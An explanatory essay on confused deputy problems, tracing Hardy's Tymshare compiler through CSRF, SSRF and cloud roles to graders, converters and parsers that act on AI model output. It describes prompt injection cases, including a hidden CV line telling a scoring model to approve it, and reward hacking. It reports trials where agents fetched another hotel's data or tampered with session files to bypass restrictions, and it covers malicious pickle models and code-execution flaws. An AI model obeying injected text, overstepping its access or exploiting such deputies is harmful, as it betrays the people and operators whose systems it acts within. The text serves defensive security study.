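# Confused deputy problems when privileged services consume AI outputs

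## What is a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something that its requester had no right to bring about. The requester is whoever supplies the input the program acts on. Nobody has to break into the program or steal a password from it, because it carries out an ordinary request by ordinary means. The harm arises because the program is allowed to do things that the requester is not. The term dates from 1988, and security engineers have since found the problem in web browsers, web servers and cloud computing.

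The software around AI models is a newer setting for the confused deputy problem. A model under training or test writes answers, code and files. Other programs then score the answers, convert the files, and build and run the code. These programs usually have more privilege than the model. For instance, a scoring program can write to the record of scores, and a build machine may hold the credentials for publishing software. As with other deputies, the question is whether such a program can end up using its permissions on behalf of the requester, which here is a model.

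### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article that tells what Hardy calls "a nearly true story". The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and to write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory where it was stored.

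The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found the license, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Each part of the system had worked as designed. Customers were allowed to name an output file, the compiler needed to write in SYSX, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. But nothing checked whether this customer was allowed to write to BILL.

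Hardy considers several repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to put output files in other directories. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. All of these repairs would require the compiler's programmers to keep a list of what other people consider sensitive, including files that do not exist yet.

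The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first. It became wrong, though nobody had changed it, when somebody gave the compiler its license. To foresee the trouble, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Tymshare's rules for opening files also kept growing more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

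Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources": the customer who ran it and the license. It should have used the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but the system gave it no way to state which one each request relied on.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, select one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would now correctly fail. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the new call did not obviously extend to the system's other kinds of authority besides file access.

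### Names and rights

Two terms help apply the diagnosis to other cases. *Authority* is what a program can cause to happen, through its own permissions or through other programs. *Designation* is naming the thing to act on, such as a file, as distinct from having the right to act on it. In the compiler story, the customer supplied the designation and the license supplied the authority.

*Ambient authority* is permission that applies automatically to whatever a program does, without being attached to a particular request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. On Unix, for example, a program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or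 fails depending on the account the program runs under. The compiler's authority over SYSX was ambient in this sense.

Systems of this kind usually use access control lists. Each file has a list of who may read or write to it, and the operating system checks that list. The main alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it.

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described access rights as a table, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource. An access control list is one column of that table, stored with the resource, and a list of capabilities is one row, held by the subject. Miller and colleagues argue that the two are not equivalent, because their references point in opposite directions. An entry in an access control list points from the resource to the subject, so the subject needs some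 other way to indicate the resource, normally a file name, and the name and the right are passed separately. A capability points from the subject to the resource, so it can both identify the resource and carry the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no system of access control lists can have it. They call the widespread belief that the difference is superficial the "Equivalence Myth".

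The static table also leaves out how rights change over time and how finely a system divides them. In practice, access control lists assign rights to user accounts, so every program a person starts gets that person's full rights. Capability systems assign rights to each running program separately, so a program can start with only the rights its job requires.

With capabilities, the customer in the compiler example passes the compiler a capability to the chosen output file instead of a file name. The compiler also holds a capability to STAT, which the administrators gave it for the statistics, so it neither needs nor has a general license over SYSX. It writes the statistics using the administrators' capability and the debugging output using the customer's. A customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability to it and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Typing the name has no effect because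 the compiler no longer looks up names.

This can be done on an ordinary computer. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a version in which a small launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file, then hands the open file to the compiler. Hardy's company went further and built an operating system, KeyKOS, that used capabilities throughout. Its engineers had feared that the capabilities would fill most of the storage, but Hardy reports that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms.

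Capabilities do not make every deputy safe, and Miller and colleagues do not claim they do. A program that holds many capabilities and tries each one until it gains access is as easy to misuse as the compiler was. To avoid this, the program must keep track of what each capability is for, which is much easier when the capability arrives with the request.

A second limit is more relevant to AI. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) summarises work by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, who studied these attacks in a small formal programming language. They found that capabilities block the classic attack, in which the requester designates the privileged resource. Capabilities do not block every attack in which the deputy rightly holds the capability and the requester influences how the deputy uses it, for example by controlling the value it writes. In Hardy's setting, a customer who could not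 reach BILL could still distort the statistics in STAT by compiling many unusual programs. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) also points out that a program can easily pass a capability to another program but cannot easily narrow it first.

### Browsers, servers and cloud accounts

Most computers still run on ambient authority, and the compiler's problem has come back in new forms. In *cross-site request forgery*, the deputy is a web browser. When someone signs in to a bank, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, and sends it with later requests to the bank. If that person then visits a malicious page, the page can cause the browser to send the bank a transfer request. If the browser attaches the cookie to this request too, the bank's server accepts it as valid and moves the money. The request combines the malicious page's designation with the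 authority of the user's cookie. According to MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, the most common defence for web forms is for the bank to put an unpredictable value in its own pages and refuse any request without it.

In *server-side request forgery*, the confused deputy is a web server. Many web applications fetch an address that a user supplies, for instance to preview a page. If the application does not validate the address, the user can point it at a machine inside the organisation's own network. A firewall that would have blocked the user lets the request through because it comes from the server. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) describes how an intruder in the 2019 breach got a misconfigured firewall to pass requests to an internal cloud service that hands out temporary credentials. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), part of a widely used list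 of web security risks, advises developers to specify the permitted destinations rather than rely on a list of forbidden ones.

SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025) reported that OWASP moved server-side request forgery into the broader category of broken access control when it revised its Top 10 list in 2025. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) notes that the category now also covers cross-site request forgery. Both seem to belong there, since in each a server accepts an intermediary's authority as if it were the requester's.

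The cloud version involves companies that work for many customers. AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a firm that monitors its customers' cloud spending. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that the firm can take on to look inside that customer's account. The role's identifier is not secret. A second customer can therefore give the firm the first customer's identifier and pass it off as its own, and the firm then uses its access to the first customer's account on the second customer's behalf. To prevent this, the firm assigns every customer a unique "external ID" and includes it in each request it makes for that customer. The first customer sets the role to refuse requests with any other ID. This works because the firm sets the ID and its customers cannot alter it. The method is quite close to Hardy's switching of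 hats, because each request now identifies the customer it is made for.

### When the requester is an AI model

A language model by itself only produces text. An *agent* is a model together with software that passes the model's requests to tools, which might run commands, edit files or browse the web, and returns the results to the model. An agent can itself be a confused deputy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) counts every agent that acts for a chain of people or programs as a potential one. An agent can also have the same role as the Tymshare customer, supplying input that a more privileged program acts on.

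Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that might have no access to the internet or to the company's other machines. The sandbox limits what the agent can do directly. Many other programs use the agent's files and answers outside the sandbox, and it does not restrict what those programs do with them.

Some of those programs are part of evaluations. An *evaluation* is a test for an AI system, and a *grader* is the program or model that scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes graders made of ordinary code, language models that grade from a written rubric, and human graders. Graders have to read the tested model's output, and some also act on it. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, the agent changes the code of a real software project and the grader then runs the project's test suite, which runs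 the agent's code. In another example from Anthropic, one model writes a short brief with quotations, and the grader fetches every web address the brief cites to check that the quotations are there. This is a sensible way to catch invented quotations, but it also lets the writer choose which addresses the grader requests, as in server-side request forgery. This does no harm as long as the grader can't reach anything that the writer couldn't.

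The limit that Rajani, Garg and Rezk identified also applies to graders. A grader has to write a score where the tested model cannot write, and the score has to depend on what the model produced. A capability can ensure that the grader writes only to the right entry in the right file, but not that the model deserved the score.

The number matters more when it feeds back into training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. The *reward pipeline* is the software that turns graded outputs into this training signal. Its authority is unusual because it can change the model itself. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

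Other services handle a model's output without judging it. A *converter* changes a file from one form to another, such as an uploaded dataset into a web page preview or a trained model into a different file format. It runs on the service operator's machines, with whatever access those machines have. A *CI (continuous integration) runner* is a machine that automatically builds, tests or publishes code when somebody submits a change, and it often holds the credentials needed to publish. If an agent wrote the change, the runner executes the agent's code on the same machine as any such credentials.

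A program that reads AI output is also exposed to *prompt injection* if it is itself a language model. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although the text's author had no right to instruct it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers learned to fix it by sending commands and data to the database separately. They can't do this with a language model, because it takes in everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore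 calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that developers can reduce the risk but probably never remove it, whereas they can remove it from classical confused deputies. A model that grades another model's work faces the same risk, because the answer it grades could contain instructions.

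## When does a service that reads AI output become a confused deputy?

### Two arrangements with one name

Most research on AI agents treats the model as the deputy. The agent holds a user's credentials, reads an email or web page that a stranger wrote, and follows an instruction in it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a deputy that "spends privileges on the user's behalf". *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses the term the same way, for an agent whose legitimate authority an attacker exploits by injecting text.

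With graders, converters and build runners, the model is instead the requester, and the deputy is an ordinary program with more privilege. No third party has to be involved. The model might produce the harmful request by mistake, to get a high score, or because someone misled it, and the service fails in the same way in each case.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, studies this arrangement in agent frameworks, the software that turns a model's text into tool calls. Before running a call, a framework typically checks that the tool is on the agent's list and that the arguments have the right form. A request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account passes both checks because it names a listed tool and a well-formed account number. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that none checks by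 default whether the agent is allowed to use the particular values in a call. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code carried out this payout change. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells a product for the problem, reached a similar result for LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Both findings concern the defaults, since developers can add the missing check themselves.

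The two arrangements can also form a chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The inbox agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service makes the payment. The inbox agent acted as a deputy for whoever wrote the message, and the finance agent as a deputy for the inbox agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the link between the agents as a failure in its own right, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate.

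The confused deputy can be an ordinary program instead of the finance agent. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* warns that prompts can control what a model writes, so passing the output on unchecked is similar to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality". Someone with no access to a company's converter might therefore reach it by publishing a web page that the company's agent will read. A check at the converter would work regardless of what caused the model's request. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a prompt injection and a backdoor planted in the model during training look the same at this point, because both arrive as a proposed call.

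### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, represent permissions as a graph. Its points are users, programs and resources, and R is the set of arrows between them, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. In their definition, a confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

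For example, an employee who has no access to the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query. Checking the employee's identity would not help, because the employee is not impersonating anyone. The agent used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

The condition carries over to a model M, a service V and a resource x. The service is a confused deputy when:

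1. (M, x) ∉ R: the model has no right to x;
2. (V, x) ∈ R: the service has a right to x;
3. V accesses x as a consequence of M's output.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) is the source of the causal wording in the third clause, which excludes coincidences. For example, a grader that backs up the score record every night is not acting as the model's deputy, because it would make the backup whatever the model had written. Gallo also defines a right as an operation paired with a resource, so reading the score record and writing to it are separate rights.

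R has to record what each party is entitled to do rather than what it can bring about. If the model can get the service to open x, it already has authority over x in the broad sense. The service is a confused deputy when that authority exceeds what the model is entitled to do.

Suppose a file-preview converter has permission to read five files. Files 1 and 2 belong to the requester's project, files 3 and 4 belong to another project, and file 5 holds the converter's own settings. The requester has a right to files 1 and 2 only. If the operating system checks the converter's rights, all five requests succeed, and the converter acts as a confused deputy for files 3, 4 and 5. If the requester's rights are checked instead, only the requests for files 1 and 2 succeed. Hardy's compiler went wrong because the system checked only the compiler's rights.

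The second check, unlike the first, requires the converter to know whose request it is handling. If a website puts uploads in a queue and the converter later takes them out under its own account, the requester's identity may be gone by then. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the weakness as a failure to preserve the original source of a request before forwarding it, which makes the intermediary appear to be the source.

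The converter reads its settings from file 5 on every job, so each request causes it to read a file that the requester is not allowed to read. All three clauses hold, yet nothing has gone wrong. Gallo allows for this by letting a party's rights include operations it may cause as well as those it may perform directly. The requester may cause the converter to load file 5 as settings but may not cause it to show the file as a preview.

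This works for the converter, where an administrator can write the rule down. It is harder for a grader, whose job is to record scores that the tested model isn't allowed to write itself. Every grader would count as a confused deputy unless the policy specified which scores the model is entitled to cause. The natural rule is that the model is entitled to the score its work deserves, but a table of permissions can't express that.

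*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) defines a confused deputy in terms of each request's lineage, a record of where the request started and with what authority. It proves that the problem cannot occur under certain assumptions. One is that executing programs "hold no authority of their own" outside the lineages that an independent gate has opened. A converter or grader that runs under its own standing account does not meet that condition.

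### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) give the most careful treatment of influence, as opposed to access, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They use a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner, and owners have different levels of authority. A program is a series of pieces of code, each running with some owner's authority, and the attacker writes one of the pieces. The attacker wants to change certain memory locations.

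A program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whenever it finishes, each of those locations satisfies at least one of two conditions:

1. *No adversary control.* The location would have ended with the same value whatever code the attacker had put in the blank.
2. *Direct adversary write.* The attacker, running alone with its own authority, could have put that value there.

Hardy's compiler fails both. Two different source programs leave different contents in the billing file, which the customer could not have written to directly.

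Rajani and colleagues used this definition to prove the limit mentioned in the previous section, that capabilities stop the compiler attack but not every attack in which the deputy already holds the capability. In one of their examples, the deputy writes 41 or 42 into a protected location depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls. The attacker supplies neither the location nor the number, but still decides which number is written. A grader that records "pass" or "fail" has much the same structure.

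Capabilities prevent every attack in this language if neither the privileged code nor the starting memory contains a capability to a location the attacker wants to change. Rajani and colleagues concede that such restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes"; a grader that met them, for example, would lack the capability it needs to record a score.

Surapani and colleagues write that under a strict capability discipline "the confused deputy cannot arise". This claim is too strong if "confused deputy" covers influence over values as well as the choice of target. Gallo limits the claim to the classical, single-step case, which is consistent with the proofs. The proofs cover only writing, so they do not apply to a converter that reads the wrong file.

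The definition is related to an older property, *information-flow integrity*, which requires that untrusted data never influence trusted data. A program has this property if, whatever attacker code fills the blank, running it from two starting memories that differ only where the attacker can write leaves the protected locations identical. Rajani and colleagues prove that every program with this property is free from confused deputy attacks, but that the reverse is false. Their counterexample has no blank for attacker code and copies data from a location the attacker can write to into a protected one. Different starting values produce different results, so the program lacks integrity. It still counts as free from confused deputy attacks because the confused deputy definition fixes the starting memory and varies only what the attacker does during the run. Anyone applying that definition to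 a grader must therefore count the model's writing of its answer as part of the run. Otherwise the answer is part of the starting memory, and the definition does not account for its influence.

Rajani and colleagues also tried labelling each value with the least trusted party whose data had affected it, and blocking writes of low-trust values to protected locations. When the labels also cover influence through branches, as in the 41-or-42 case, this prevents every confused deputy attack in their language without restricting how programs are written. However, it also halts some harmless programs. It would stop any grader from recording a score, since a score always depends on the model's answer.

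They get around this with *endorsement*. A programmer marks a piece of code as deliberately acting for a less trusted party, and the definition then excludes that code. In their example, a customer should be able to influence the compiler's bill by submitting a longer program. But once the programmer has endorsed the billing code, the theory doesn't ensure that it computes the right bill. The code that writes a grader's scores needs the same endorsement, and whether the scores are deserved then depends on how well someone designed the grading.

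### When the deputy is itself a model

An ordinary converter will run a check every time once someone has added it. A model that reads other models' output is less predictable. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, define a deputy as stochastic when three things are true of it:

1. It holds authority over more resources than the request requires, and selects which to use.
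2. Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input may lead to different choices.
3. Instructions and data reach it through a single channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the people it works for.

The third property undermines the usual remedies, which depend on the deputy being able to tell whose authority it should be using. The second limits what testing can establish, because any number of successful trials only puts a bound on the failure rate. A model grader that can call tools has all three properties. A grader that only returns a number has few resources to choose between, though text in the answer it grades could still change that number.

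Baig and colleagues work with a service that holds data for many hotels. The usual design lets the agent name a hotel and checks that the customer has a right to that hotel's data. This is the better of the two checks in the converter example, but it allows too much access when the task needs only some of the data the customer has a right to. If a requester has a right to files 1 and 2 but is working only on file 1, a misled agent could still ask for file 2 and get it.

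They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations, using an account that had a right to data from three hotels and was working on one. In 41 of the trials with the usual design, the agent received a normal-sounding request to compare figures with another hotel. The agent asked for that hotel's data in 26 of these trials, and the service supplied it every time. In the other 15, all with GPT-5.6 models, the agent declined. None of the 26 meets the formal condition above for a confused deputy, because the account had a right to both hotels' data. They count as failures only if a task can narrow the rights of the person it is for. That policy is reasonable, but it adds to the formal condition, and somebody has to state it where software can apply it.

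David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls models inherently confusable. Developers currently try to make models separate instructions from data by training them to prioritize instructions, marking which text is data, or trying to detect injections. David C doubts that these methods can fully succeed, because the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between instructions and data.

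The hotel trials suggest that models can often separate instructions from data, though results vary a great deal. Baig and colleagues tested an instruction posing as a system directive, again with the usual design. An earlier GPT configuration and a Gemini configuration each obeyed it in 18 of 18 trials, while Claude obeyed in none of 13 and the GPT-5.6 models in none of 15. When the instruction was hidden in data that the service returned, Gemini obeyed in 9 of 18 trials and the earlier GPT configuration in none. Across both kinds of attack, the GPT-5.6 models obeyed in none of 30 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 11 per cent. The claim that models cannot tell instructions from data is therefore too strong as a description of what they usually do, but a designer still cannot guarantee that a model will tell them apart.

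David C advises designers to assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. A service that reads AI output should therefore treat that output as if an attacker had written it. An ordinary program can do this because its checks need not depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

### A test for later cases

A model can get hold of something it should not have in several ways, only some of which involve a confused deputy. Dantuluri and Sundi separate confused deputies from stolen tokens, from prompt injections that widen an agent's permissions, and from sub-agents whose permissions are too broad. They assume that someone has hijacked an agent. When the model is the requester, we can divide the cases similarly by whose permission made the final action succeed, and how. The table applies this division to file 3 in the converter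 example.

| Category | How the model obtains file 3 | Whose permission it uses | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed authority | It names file 3, and the converter makes a preview as usual | The converter's | A check of the requester's rights |
| Plain software exploit | It submits a malformed file that triggers a bug and takes control of the converter | The converter's | Correct code |
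| Excess permission | It opens file 3 directly from its sandbox | Its own | A narrower grant of access |
| Stolen or exposed credentials | It finds another user's password and signs in | The other user's | Protection of the password |

The file leaks in every row, but the fixes differ. Fixing the converter's bugs doesn't stop a requester from borrowing its authority. Someone with a stolen password would still pass a check of the requester's rights, because the check uses the rights of the password's owner.

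Whether a case counts as borrowed authority or an exploit depends on what the developers intended. Some services, such as build runners, are meant to run code that arrives with a submission. If fixing every bug without changing the features or permissions would not stop the harm, it is a case of borrowed authority. One missing precaution can lead to both. OWASP lists request forgery, in which a browser or server lends its authority, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in someone's browser, as results of passing on model output unchecked.

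Excess permission is hard to distinguish from borrowed authority when a model can freely command other programs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions an agent that lacks a permission but can configure and launch another agent that has it. If the system does not limit this, the first agent effectively has the permission too. The second condition in Rajani and colleagues' definition is useful here because a model that could have made the same change directly did not need a deputy.

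When credentials are involved, one kind of failure often leads to another, so it is better to classify each step than the whole incident. In the Capital One breach, the firewall acted as a confused deputy when it passed on requests for temporary credentials, but anyone who then uses such credentials is acting with a stolen identity.

Even a single step can be hard to classify as a confused deputy problem. Baig and colleagues also tested a design in which the agent could not name a hotel because the service took the hotel from a session file. The service never accepted a call that named another hotel, but in 12 of 56 trials the agent obtained another hotel's data by changing or replacing the session file. The agent had write access that it should not have had, the file worked as a forged credential, and the service fetched the data with its own access to the database. Baig and colleagues attribute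 the failure to their test setup, since the real system uses a signed token that an agent cannot forge. Some agents also used session files from neighbouring trials, and the service's log then recorded their actions under the trial named in the file. One trial in which the model had behaved properly appeared at first to have leaked data, and the researchers had to compare timestamps to correct the error.

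## How can converters and output parsers end up acting for whoever wrote the file?

The converter in the last section let the requester use its permissions by opening a file that the requester named. A converter can also end up acting for a file's author, because opening some kinds of file runs code that the author put there, and that code has the converter's permissions. Checking the requester's rights doesn't prevent this, since the requester may be fully entitled to ask for the conversion and not know what the file contains.

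Output parsers, the programs that turn a model's text into structured requests, can fail in the same way. In that case, the author is the model, or whoever influenced what it wrote.

### How reading a file becomes running it

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. Saving it converts objects in memory into a sequence of bytes (serialization), and loading it reverses this (deserialization). Pickle, a widely used Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. Those instructions can import other software and call its functions, so a loader working as designed can let the file's author choose what the reader's computer runs. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to a tension between flexibility and security, since a format that can rebuild any object can also carry code.

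Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 common model formats by the risk that a file carries code. Pickle and four similar formats can carry any Python code. Four formats from the TensorFlow and Keras libraries carry a smaller risk, for example because a Keras model can include a custom layer written in Python. They rated the other six as safe, including safetensors, a format designed to hold weights and no code. Safetensors was developed by Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets. In July 2024, more than 55 per cent of the models on the site still used some form of pickle.

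A file can also refer to code stored somewhere else. Some model repositories include Python modules that define an unusual model design, and a loader should run these only if the user has turned on a setting to trust remote code. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, ignored that setting from version 0.10.1 until version 0.14.0, according to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker. Anyone who could influence the repository a server loaded could run code on that server at startup, before it handled any requests.

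Another route is the template that a chat model's file often includes, which is text with slots that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. Jinja2, a common template language, also allows expressions, and a program that evaluates them without restrictions may run code that the template's author wrote. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described this flaw in SGLang, another server for language models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The maintainers did not answer CERT/CC during coordination, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

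The SGLang template came from a GGUF file, a format that Zhao and colleagues had rated as safe in 2024. GGUF stores the template as ordinary text, and SGLang evaluated that text. A code-free format therefore protects a service only if the service treats every field as data.

### Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face ran a service to move its users from pickle to safetensors. A user entered a repository's name, and the service downloaded the model, loaded it and saved the weights in the new format. An official bot account then sent the result to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. Anyone could request a conversion for any public repository without the owner's credentials.

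A conversion service typically needs credentials for the storage it reads from and writes to, a way to change repositories or propose changes to them, and a network connection. Whoever wrote an uploaded file normally has none of these on the service's machine. Hugging Face's service held the bot's access token and could reach the internet. To convert a private repository, users also had to give the service their own tokens.

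In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use a malicious model to exploit this access. According to *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the service loaded models with PyTorch's ordinary loading function, which runs any code in a pickle file. HiddenLayer first tested a crafted model on a local copy of the service, then submitted one to the real service, which ran the code, contacted a web address the company controlled and opened a pull request as usual.

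The same code could have accessed the bot's token. HiddenLayer did not take the token, but concluded that an attacker could have used it to send pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site. It also built an imitation of the service and found that changes to the running program remained after the page was reloaded. On the real service, one malicious file could therefore have altered the models that later users converted.

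Under the previous section's categories, running the file's code was borrowed authority, because the loader had no bug and the service had chosen to load files from strangers. Taking the token would have been theft of exposed credentials. The service ran in a sandbox, but the token was inside it with the untrusted code. HiddenLayer thought most of the risk fell on the site's users rather than on Hugging Face.

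The token was valuable because repository owners trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Owners also can't review changes to a model's weights by reading them, as they might with ordinary code. HiddenLayer found that, among the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, those with merged changes from the bot had more than 16 million downloads in the previous month. It reported no tampering and left open whether anyone had abused the service before.

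A year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had listed the PyTorch conversion tool as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. Anyone who ran the conversion script by hand had to get past a safety warning, but the web service ran the same loading code without that step. HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards, but does not report which it did.

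### Malicious uploads and dataset scripts

To search all of Hugging Face for malicious code, Zhao and colleagues built a scanner and ran it for more than three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, and identified 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a similar format and 15 used custom Keras layers. Some of the code gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it, and some stole browser passwords. The totals include harmless demonstrations by researchers.

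About 1 in 7,800 models was malicious, as was about 1 in 730 of the 6,578 datasets that came with a script. Both figures could be too low, because there was no reliable collection of known malicious files for measuring how many the scanner missed. They also don't measure how many people a malicious upload reaches. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Running its loader script on a Windows machine installed password-stealing software.

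Some datasets use unusual file formats, so their authors could upload a Python program, called a dataset script, to read them. Hugging Face's datasets library ran that script by default when someone loaded the dataset, with that person's permissions. The website's dataset viewer, which shows a preview of the data, was also exposed. In a forum reply, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face said it had disabled the viewer for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it, and recommended formats such as CSV and Parquet, which store data without a program.

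The library later began to require users' explicit consent before it ran a script. Version 4.0.0 removed support for scripts in July 2025, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. It also removed the consent setting, so users can no longer choose to take the risk. The change broke some datasets. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a well-known test for AI assistants, no longer loaded because it relied on a script. Someone replied that nobody had yet had time to convert it.

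The July 2026 intrusion began with a malicious dataset. In its account, trackr.live points out that removing scripts from a library on users' computers does not show what the company's own servers will run.

### Parsers that trusted a model's output

When a model uses a tool, it writes a tool call, which is text that names the tool and gives a value for each argument. A parser on the server finds the call and converts the values, for example turning the characters "12" into a number. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, contained a flaw known as CVE-2025-9141. If the parser did not recognise an argument's type, it passed the text to a Python function that evaluates expressions, so an argument the model wrote could run as code on the server.

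CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) reproduces the 21 August 2025 advisory that disclosed the flaw and listed 0.10.1.1 as the fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as affected, with a severity of 8.8. A server was vulnerable only if its operator had switched on tool calling and selected this parser. An attacker also needed a login and had to get the model to put code in an argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* attributes the flaw's less-than-critical rating to the need for valid credentials.

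A logged-in user was allowed to send prompts and read answers, and the model was allowed to propose tool calls, but neither was allowed to run code on the server. The server process could run code, and no check ensured that the tool call's argument was treated only as data. The severity score is based on a hostile user, but code that the model wrote into an argument by mistake would also have run, because the parser could not distinguish it from an attack.

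A few months earlier, a milder flaw had appeared in another vLLM parser, which used a complicated text pattern to detect tool calls. With some inputs, the time needed to check the pattern grew exponentially. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), published on 30 May 2025, rates the flaw at 6.5 and lists the affected versions as 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. An attacker could slow the server or make it unavailable, but could not read or change data.

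The agent framework LangChain saves its own objects in a format that identifies them with a reserved marker, but its saving functions did not check whether ordinary data already contained that marker. When LangChain read the data back, it could load text that a model had written as one of its own objects. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3. It affected versions of the core library before 0.3.81, and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5.

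The security company Cyata (2025), which reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, found that it could expose secrets such as access keys. By default, LangChain's loader filled in secrets from the server's environment when an object referenced them. Some of the objects it could create also made network requests as soon as they were created, so secrets could leave the server even if the attacker never saw the model's answer. Cyata did not find a way to run code through the loader alone. The flaw was a missing step in the saving code that had gone unnoticed for two and a half years.

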